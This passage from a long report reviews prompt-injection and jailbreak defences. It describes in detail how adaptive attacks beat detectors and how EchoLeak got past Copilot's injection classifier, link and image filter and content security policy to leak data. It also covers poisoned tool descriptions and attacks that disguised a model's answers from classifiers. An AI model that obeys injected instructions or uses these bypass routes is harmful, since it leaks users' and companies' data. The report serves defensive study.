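The other defences did little better. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama model retrained to ignore instructions that arrive inside data. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the search program's attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

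MELON, one of the two defences with a hidden check, runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the injected text, since the user's request was missing from the second run. With a Llama model as the agent, the search program broke 76% of scenarios without a description of this mechanism and 95% after the researchers provided one, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

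Nasr and colleagues left out one type of defence, in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't change a finished plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the scenarios. But the agent is less flexible and can't, for example, do whatever an email requests, because it would have to read the email before planning its actions.

### Why the attacks pass

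Many of the injections that worked presented the attacker's action as a routine step in an office procedure. They contained no order to disregard the user and nothing plainly harmful.

In the example of the insurer's assistant, a garage's repair estimate may include a legitimate request to send a copy of the insurer's confirmation to the garage's accounts department. A fraudster's estimate may include the same request with the fraudster's address. The two texts differ only in the address, and neither shows who owns it. A detector that reads only the text will give both nearly the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Flagging both would lose the insurer legitimate estimates, while passing both would send the confirmation to the fraudster.

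More training examples of this kind wouldn't help much either, because the same wording would carry both labels. The two cases differ in whether the user wanted anything sent and whether the company knows the recipient, neither of which is in the text. A second detector that also reads only the text would have the same problem, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

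### Altered characters and adversarial wording

Attackers can also change the surface of an attack while keeping its content the same. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, measured how well this works against six detectors. The researchers, from Lancaster University and the AI security company Mindgard, disclosed the weaknesses to the detectors' makers before publishing.

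Hackett and colleagues altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks using 12 techniques that disguise text by changing its characters. They also used eight existing algorithms that find the words that most affect the detector's output, then replace or misspell them. The table gives the average share of altered prompts that each detector labelled harmless. A dash means they did not test the detector on that type of attack.

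| Detector | Altered characters: injections | Altered characters: jailbreaks | Adversarial wording: injections | Adversarial wording: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88% | 92% | 15% | 36% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 51% | 95% | 24% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 60% | 63% | 13% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 73% | 3% | 13% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | – | 68% | – |
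| Nvidia NeMo Guard | – | 73% | – | 65% |

Hackett and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures measure only how often attacks evaded the detector, so the rate of successful attacks on a whole system would be lower.

Success rates for individual character techniques varied widely around the averages. One got every prompt past every detector, while the least effective worked on 27% of the injections and 8% of the jailbreaks.

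Altered characters look easier to defend against than rewording. A firewall can convert odd characters to ordinary ones before the detector reads the text, and Protect AI's second version let through far fewer such prompts than its first. Rewording is harder to undo because a sentence has no standard form to convert it back to. Rewording injections barely helped them get past Meta's detector, though, so this weakness varies by product.

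### Does the attacker need to see the score?

A vendor could object that the search program had an unrealistic advantage, because it received the detector's confidence score after each try. If a change lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.80, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the detector still blocks the text. A deployed product doesn't have to reveal its score, and many block the request without doing so.

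The objection has some merit against the 90% figures, but the contestants broke every challenge without ever seeing a score. They did see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a criminal who plants text in a stranger's document usually would not. The contest therefore shows that attackers can succeed without a score, but leaves open whether they can succeed without any feedback.

Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label, without a score, but altered characters still got 72% of injections past it and adversarial wording 63%. Hackett and colleagues then ranked the words in each prompt using scores from the second version of Protect AI's detector, which anyone can download, and used the ranking to attack Azure. Success on injections rose for seven of the eight wording techniques, by about ten percentage points at most, so hiding the score helps less when attackers can practise on a similar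 detector that is freely available.

An attacker who learns only whether each message was flagged can still defeat a classifier, given enough queries. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, did this to two companies' deployed classifiers. The attacks took 660,000 queries for one and 800,000 for the other, and set off a great many flags. The researchers' accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer would probably have lost access long before finishing, provided the operator was counting flags and not just blocking individual messages.

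Nasr and colleagues describe detectors as "useful—but limited". They say detectors are easy to deploy and have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026), which tested small open models on a fixed list of attacks, similarly found that lightweight defences reduced straightforward attacks, but that long prompts built around extended reasoning consistently bypassed them. Many of the attacks a public chatbot receives are probably copied from the internet by people who won't persist, and a detector can block a good number of these.

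### Newer detectors in 2026

Detectors have improved since these studies, though mostly against attacks that resemble their training data. The clearest example is in *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack program that chooses and combines strategies according to what the target blocks. Its pool of strategies grows over time and held 200 by the time of the test. In a static test on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, Alibaba's recent detector Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of the prompts. The adaptive program disguised 99.7% of HarmBench's requests well enough to get them past the same detector, in an average of 2.7 queries. Against YuFeng-XGuard, another recent detector, its success rate was 99.2%. As in the study by Hackett and colleagues, success here means fooling the detector, not getting a harmful answer.

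Qi and colleagues then used the attack program to train a better detector. Starting from Qwen3Guard, they repeatedly attacked the current version and trained it on the results. The final version flagged an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public test sets, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. They also kept some families of attack out of the training, which gave a better test of how the detector handles new attacks. These succeeded 54% of the time against an early version and still succeeded 26% of the time against the last.

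Qi and colleagues' training also shows why false positives are so hard to avoid. The attack program disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the detector wouldn't learn to flag every disguised prompt. The finished detector wrongly flagged 20% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When they trained it without the disguised harmless prompts, it wrongly flagged 41%, and with no harmless prompts at all, 75%. Both of these versions caught more attacks than the finished one, so a comparison of detection rates alone would rank the finished detector last.

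Training against adaptive attacks also seems to help detectors for web-browsing agents. *WARD* (2026) describes such a detector that kept near-perfect recall (the detection rate) when injected text also targeted the detector itself, while existing detectors lost much of their recall.

Some newer products use a different design. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems, including general-purpose language models asked to act as judges and Jev, a TypeSafe AI product that answers preset questions with probabilities. An adaptive search got past Jev on 5 of 50 harmful requests and past GPT-6 Astra, acting as a judge, on 11 of 50. Li and colleagues say the gap could be due to chance. Both results look far better than those of the 2025 detectors, but the attackers were different, and a search with DARWIN's resources might have got past both systems more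 often.

The judges' drawbacks are false alarms and delay. On harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, Jev flagged 27% and the language models between 9% and 17%. Jev answered in 0.7 seconds and the language models in 4 to 24 seconds, whereas firewall vendors advertise delays of well under a tenth of a second. Jev's speed also helps attackers, because the adaptive search ran about eight times faster against it.

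Li and colleagues found that robustness on one task is a poor predictor of robustness on another. Forged data fields that never got a harmful request past Jev made it miss 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. A single false statement made Llama Guard 3, an older Meta classifier, miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. The same statement made Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flag more injections.

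In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A much simpler defence, ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This probably works because the operator knows exactly which secrets to protect, so the code doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. The same check would not stop a forged request to send a routine email.

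Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) came closest to rerunning the 2025 experiment. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Google's outside defences switched on. Their program broke 6 of the 80 (7.5%) within 25 queries. In 2025, the search program broke 90% of the scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Model Armor, half of them within about 22 queries, so roughly 45% of all scenarios had been broken by that point. The drop from 45% to 7.5% is large, but the attack program, the model and the defences had all changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the detectors.

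The main tests by Kurakin and colleagues left the outside defences off and allowed up to 320 queries. The attacker's goals were harmless actions that the user hadn't asked for, which a model has less reason to refuse. With Gemini 4 Argon directing the attack, the program broke 99 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 34 against Gemini 4 Argon itself. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash directed the attack against Gemini 4 Argon, it broke at most one scenario in a hundred within the first 150 queries, compared with 13 when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker.

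## EchoLeak and the filtering of emails, documents and tool results

Indirect prompt injection has also worked against a widely used product. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's confidential data to an outsider. The employee who received the email didn't have to open it or click anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

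Copilot answers employees' questions using text it retrieves from their mailboxes, files and chats, and from the company's internal sites. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can email an employee, so an outsider's text can end up in the same prompt as the company's secrets.

### How EchoLeak got past each safeguard

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is an account of the attack from the team that found it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the published material without reproducing the attack.

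The researchers first had to get Copilot to retrieve their email, which it does only if the email seems relevant to the employee's question. They couldn't know what the employee would ask, so they wrote a long email that touched on many ordinary office topics. The employee still has to ask Copilot something for the attack to work, although security researchers call it "zero-click".

Microsoft's first safeguard was a detector for "cross-prompt injection attacks" (XPIA), its name for indirect prompt injection. The detector should have stopped the email before the model read it. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Office emails are full of requests to the recipient, so little in the wording distinguished the attack from ordinary email.

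The second safeguard removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, but an attacker could have it write a link whose address contained stolen data, and clicking the link would send the data to the attacker's server. Markdown, the formatting language of Copilot's answers, allows several ways to write a link, and Microsoft's filter missed some of them.

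A user has to click a link to open it, but the browser fetches an image automatically when it displays the answer. The filter should have removed external images too, but it had the same gap.

The third safeguard was a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load images and other content. The attacker's server wasn't on Copilot's list, but many of Microsoft's own domains were. One of them, a Teams domain, ran a service that would fetch any web address on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then fetched an address on the attacker's server that contained the data. The researchers had already found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation first.

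Copilot also cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee afterwards, but the email asked the recipient not to mention it, and Copilot left it out of the citations.

Microsoft (2025) divides defences against indirect injection into probabilistic ones, such as detectors, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. EchoLeak got past both kinds. The link filter and the content security policy were deterministic, but each covered fewer cases than its designers intended, and the guarantees did not extend to the rest.

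A complete link filter would have stopped both the link and the image, while a stricter content security policy would have stopped only the image, leaving a version of the attack that needed the user to click the link.

Ravia argues that the clearest warning sign was an outsider's email directing the model to private data elsewhere in the prompt, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". He suggests that firewalls should look for this, and Aim developed one that does. But such a firewall might raise many false alarms, because a supplier can legitimately email an employee asking them to check something in the company's files.

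### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Microsoft made partial fixes by April 2025 and finished the repair on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

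There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. The advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, says in its Q&A page *EchoLeak* that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Neither page explains how Microsoft established this. Microsoft runs the service, so it should have better records than its customers, who would have seen at most a broken image.

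The discoverers' two accounts differ on whether a company could have protected itself. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. The question-and-answer page says companies can label sensitive files or set Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict the use of external messages, so the setting to ignore external emails may have been added with the fix.

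### Similar leaks in 2026

Copilot had similar flaws both before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed it that July.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published a chain of flaws that could let attackers steal sign-in codes, emails and files after a single click. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the chain combined an injected prompt with two ordinary web security bugs. Two months later, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another chain from Varonis, CoSnitch, which used malicious links and planted false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has fixed CoSnitch on its servers.

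Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, demonstrated a more flexible attack than EchoLeak. Once a user had asked Copilot about a malicious document, the attacker could send prompts into that chat, read the replies and choose the next prompt based on what Copilot had found. An EchoLeak attacker had to write all the instructions in advance.

The closest successor to EchoLeak comes from the same team. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attack chains in Copilot that begin with an email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and that traffic left Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment, despite a documented block. Microsoft fixed the three chains between 17 September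 and 15 November, and Cato knows of no attacks on customers.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on images supports it. In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had blocked data theft through Markdown images and that it looks for variants of every flaw reported to it, yet an image address could still be used to steal data in 2026.

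Other assistants have had the same problem. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with visually hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, when connected to Gmail, collect private data and send it to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the agent's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed this flaw, ShadowLeak, in early August 2025. The four 2026 cases all concern Copilot, perhaps only because more researchers test it.

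### Firewalls between an agent and its tools

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a pair of firewalls for agents. One language model checks each tool call and another checks each reply. Both models use a fixed prompt and need no special training.

The first model, the Minimizer, filters the data that the agent sends to a tool. It receives this data with the user's request and the tool's description, and removes whatever the task doesn't require. If the insurer's agent included the customer's bank details when booking a repair, the Minimizer should delete them.

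The second, the Sanitizer, rewrites the tool's reply to remove any text that looks like an injected instruction, and the agent sees only the rewritten version. As with masking, this keeps the useful part of the document, such as the prices in a repair estimate.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested both with a fixed attack on AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used. GPT-4o was the agent. The table also includes Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and CaMeL, which restricts the agent's actions. The CaMeL figures come from its creators' own tests.

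| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 83% | 50% |
| Injection detector | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Spotlighting | 42% | 72% | 56% |
| Minimizer | 18% | 70% | 50% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74% | 69% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 54% | 55% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack and reduced the number of completed tasks far less than the detector did. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer. They attributed the failures to the agent's own mistakes in seven tasks and to the removal of necessary text in two.

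Adding the Minimizer reduced completed tasks from 74% to 58% and couldn't lower the attack success rate, which was already zero. The Minimizer might still be worth having for attacks that the Sanitizer misses, but the fixed attack included none.

With the Sanitizer in place, the attack success rate was also 0% on a version of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and at most 0.3% on InjecAgent, a collection of simulated tool replies. On Agent Security Bench, 16% of attacks still succeeded, so the paper's claim of "perfect security" on all four benchmarks is too strong. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the 16% to attacks whose tools do nothing harmful, so there is no reason for the Sanitizer to remove those attacks.

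### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined three of the benchmarks and found faults in all of them, and they did not take their own high scores as proof that the problem was solved.

In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. Some checks are also too strict. An agent that correctly sends a summary to a colleague fails if the colleague also receives a second message. With these faults corrected, an agent without a defence completed 72% of tasks under attack, up from 61%.

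The fault in Agent Security Bench was more serious. The benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from all the tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 74% to 9%. The benchmark's measure of usefulness was also flawed, because a model could get a perfect score by calling every available tool.

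InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness, so a defence that deleted every tool reply would get a perfect score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to stop relying on InjecAgent and on Agent Security Bench's scores.

They also thought the attacks were too weak, since many follow a rigid format that a language model easily recognises. So they attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The standard attacks never succeeded. Prewritten injections disguised as trustworthy background information raised the success rate to 12.5%. A language model that knew about the defence and revised its attempts over ten rounds raised it to 30%.

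PromptArmor, another defence that uses a language model to find and remove injections, did much worse. Its published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.5%, but the three stages together raised it to 75.5%. The Sanitizer's 30% may also be too favourable, since Nasr and colleagues limited their search program to 800 queries per scenario.

Where a filter sits matters as much as how accurate it is. EchoLeak leaked data through an image in Copilot's answer, not through a tool call, so a Minimizer would not have inspected it.

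### Poisoned tool descriptions

Agents also read text that these two firewalls don't clean. Under MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, each tool comes with a plain-language description of what it does and how to use it. The tool's publisher writes the description, and the agent reads it while deciding what to do. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker adds instructions to the description.

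The researchers built 32 test cases in an isolated environment, with harms that ranged from deleting files to sending out private data. In each case the user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of a document. They ran each case five times on each of eight models, or 160 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if they found its effects, such as a new file or an entry in a server's log.

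The average attack success rate ranged from 72% for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents usually also completed the user's request, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Altering the description of a tool already in use succeeded more often than introducing a new tool (95% compared with 83%). All eight models are old by now, and newer ones may resist these attacks better.

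Liu and colleagues then added filters based on Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to two of the models. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o and rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 160 runs, that means roughly 24 fewer successful attacks on GPT-4o and three more on Gemini.

Three runs could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that the filter helped GPT-4o only a little and did not help Gemini, but weak evidence that it made Gemini worse. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call such guardrails potentially counterproductive. They suggest that the filter's system prompt interfered with Gemini's own refusals, but report no test of that explanation.

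Their explanation of why the filter missed so much is more convincing. A tool description is supposed to contain instructions. A genuine one may require the agent to read a settings file first or to send dates in a certain format, and the attacker presents the harmful step as one more requirement. The description of a currency converter, for example, might include an instruction to attach the customer's claims file so that the tool can confirm the rate. That instruction contains nothing violent, abusive or otherwise forbidden, so a filter would have to detect that converting currency doesn't require a claims file.

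The firewalls of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who assume that the tools themselves are secure, might not help either. The Sanitizer cleans a tool's replies, but the agent reads the tool's description before it calls the tool. The Minimizer could detect that the claims file is unrelated to the user's request, but it uses the tool's description to decide what the tool needs, so the false requirement could mislead it too.

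In some runs, DeepSeek and Claude models carried out the attack, then detected the damage and reversed it, for instance by restoring a deleted file. Liu and colleagues consider this promising, though it can't undo a data leak.

A guard that reasons at length might judge such cases better, but an attacker can overload it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied guards that write an analysis before allowing each of an agent's actions. Text planted in material the agent reads made these analyses 13 to 63 times longer, and in the worst case the delay grew 148-fold. If several agents share a guard, one document can delay them all. The operator can limit the length of the analysis, but when the guard reaches the limit, allowing the action removes the protection and blocking it lets the attacker stop legitimate work.

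### Limiting what the agent can do

Filters try to recognise harmful text. The alternative is to assume that some will get through and limit the damage, and Microsoft advises developers to treat indirect injection as inevitable. The programmer Simon Willison calls the conditions that make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak depended on all three, so removing any one would have prevented the theft, but an assistant that can't read outside emails or internal files is much less useful.

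Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data can limit the damage. Spotlighting is meant to do this by marking the untrusted data, but the model can still follow instructions inside it. Separation is more reliable if the model that chooses the actions never receives that data.

Narrow permissions reduce what an attacker can reach. Copilot normally has the same access as the employee using it. A company can label certain files so that Copilot won't summarise them, but employees then lose its help with those files. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that permission to use a whole tool is often too broad, because an agent allowed to send emails can put secrets in an ordinary-looking one.

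A third option is to ask the user to approve any risky action. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for example, but the user has to send it. This works only for actions that the designers recognise as risky. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded an image, and few designers would think to ask permission for that. People who approve dozens of routine actions a day will also probably stop reading the requests.

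### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in March 2025, combines separation with permissions for each piece of data. Suppose an employee of the insurer asks an agent to read a garage's estimate and email the garage a confirmation of the price. One model reads only this request and writes a short program to find the estimate, extract the price and the address, and send the confirmation. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the estimate and supplies the two values. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

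If the estimate contains an instruction to send the claims file to a stranger, the first model never receives it and can't add that step to the plan. The second model reads the instruction but can't send anything. A fraudster could instead give a false address for the garage. The software would record that this address came from an outside document, and a policy could require that confirmations go only to addresses in the company's records. A detector that reads only the estimate lacks this information.

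CaMeL doesn't check whether the data is true, so if the second model reports a false price, the agent will still confirm it. Someone also has to write the policies, which protect only against the actions they cover. CaMeL would have stopped EchoLeak only if its operator had treated displaying an outside image as a way of sending data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even the restricted form of Python used for the plans is flexible enough to make it hard to prove in advance where data can go. It recommends a language designed for the purpose instead.

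The protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. With no attack under way, CaMeL completed 54% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 83% for an undefended agent. The 29-point gap is approximate, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published ones, which have a margin of about ten points. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, 55% compared with 50%, but most of a company's requests aren't attacks.

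CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. On two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, it took two and a half times as long as the firewall.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of cooperating agents, describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest". That is hard to reconcile with the 29-point gap reported by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, although they were promoting a rival defence and their figures are for GPT-4o. A newer model may write better plans and fail fewer tasks.

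The Sanitizer also let nothing through on the fixed attack and completed more tasks than CaMeL, at 74%, but its attack success rate rose to 30% when the attacks were disguised and adapted. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack's wording, so rewording should help an attacker much less. The insurer might reasonably use CaMeL for an agent that pays claims, where an employee can finish failed tasks by hand, and a Sanitizer for an agent that only summarises documents and can't send anything out.

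## Anthropic's classifiers for a narrow set of dangerous requests

Anthropic built an AI firewall that protects only its own Claude models, whereas most AI firewalls have to protect any customer's application against almost any attack. Anthropic's firewall began as a way to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which cut the success rate of one large set of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

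The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues worry less about a single leaked answer, because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed help at many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" in the name is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. (Anthropic also uses the word for a separate document about Claude's values.) For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals. The permitted list gives the classifier harmless examples that are close to the forbidden ones. Without them, it could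 learn to treat chemistry in general as dangerous.

A language model then uses the list to write training data, starting with questions that cover every category and then adding harmful and harmless answers to them. Ordinary Claude would refuse much of this work, so Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse. Another model removes any refusals that still appear.

Next, software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known jailbreak styles. Each new version keeps the original label, so the classifier learns to recognize the content however it is presented. The helpful-only model also uses descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to generate new attacks, including some that span several messages. Finally, the researchers add a pool of harmless text from contractors to keep false positives down.

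Each example gets its label from the list, so Anthropic can cover a new subject by rewriting the list and generating new data, without collecting real attacks and labeling them by hand.

### Stopping an answer midway

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt before Claude answers. It also blocks prompts meant to set up a private code between the user and the model, because the output classifier reads only the answer and might be unable to decode it.

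Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check at the end would come too late. After every token, the output classifier therefore estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

The training data has labels only for whole answers, so the training program compares the score at every token with that answer's label. At first it uses the current token's score, *s*, then gradually shifts to the highest score so far in the answer, *m*. The combined score is (1 − ω)*s* + ω*m*, where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

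The highest score matters because the system can't restart an answer it has stopped. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on three successive tokens, with a threshold of 0.5. The system would stop it at the second token, whatever the third score was. Training on the highest score so far counts the 0.7 again at the third token, which penalises the false alarm more heavily. Using the highest score from the start of training could make training unstable, since each correction would affect only the highest-scoring token.

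### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype. It invited 405 testers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of one from a model without safeguards. About 183 testers actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, though that figure could be off by thousands.

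None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five. One report had seemed to contain all ten answers, but this was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer and would have done so even with a perfect classifier.

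Sharma and colleagues use the results to estimate how much a would-be weapon maker could gain. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of such an answer at each step of a project. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting every answer for a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present their model as an illustration. Someone who could retry or combine jailbreaks would do better.

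The prototype was also far too strict to sell, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. Anthropic therefore built a second version from a smaller model, with a longer permitted list and new thresholds. It tested this version automatically on chemical-weapons questions, using 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

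The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and under 5% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That increase in refusals is for chemical weapons alone. With a list covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

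So the system that people tested for thousands of hours is not the one with the low refusal rate. In a public challenge, people tried again to break the classifiers, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to those who succeeded. One of them found a universal jailbreak, as Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement of the next version.

### Reading the model's internal activity

That version appeared in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weaknesses of the old version. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless material, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question.

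The disguises made the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of hard science questions, but 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still considered the weakness serious, because the size of the drop varied and someone might find a disguise that reduced performance less.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made coded answers easier to recognise but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that checked every exchange first and passed on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. Many false alarms from the smaller classifier were acceptable because it didn't refuse anything by itself.

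The largest reduction in computation came from reusing Claude's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer already produces as the model processes a token. A linear probe turns these into a score in the same way as the final layer of an ordinary detector. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for a medium-sized open model, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

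A single odd token can make a probe's score jump, so training uses the average score over 16 tokens. It also gives the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. If the average scores at three points in an answer are −2, 0 and 3, their weights are proportional to e^−2, e^0 and e^3, or 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. This weighting lets the probe give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer. It also heavily penalizes confident false alarms.

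In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

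| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The new design adds less than 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude, assuming the earlier design still added about 24%.

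The refusal rate fell by less than the paper suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but when they rebuilt the earlier design and measured it alongside the others, its rate was only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than it looks, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. At each intermediate system's rate, the average would be about 1.7, so the test can't show that the final system is stronger than those. It does show that the probe saved a great deal of money without an obvious loss of protection.

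Anthropic reports that testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took much effort. It also says that the UK's AI Security Institute later made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable

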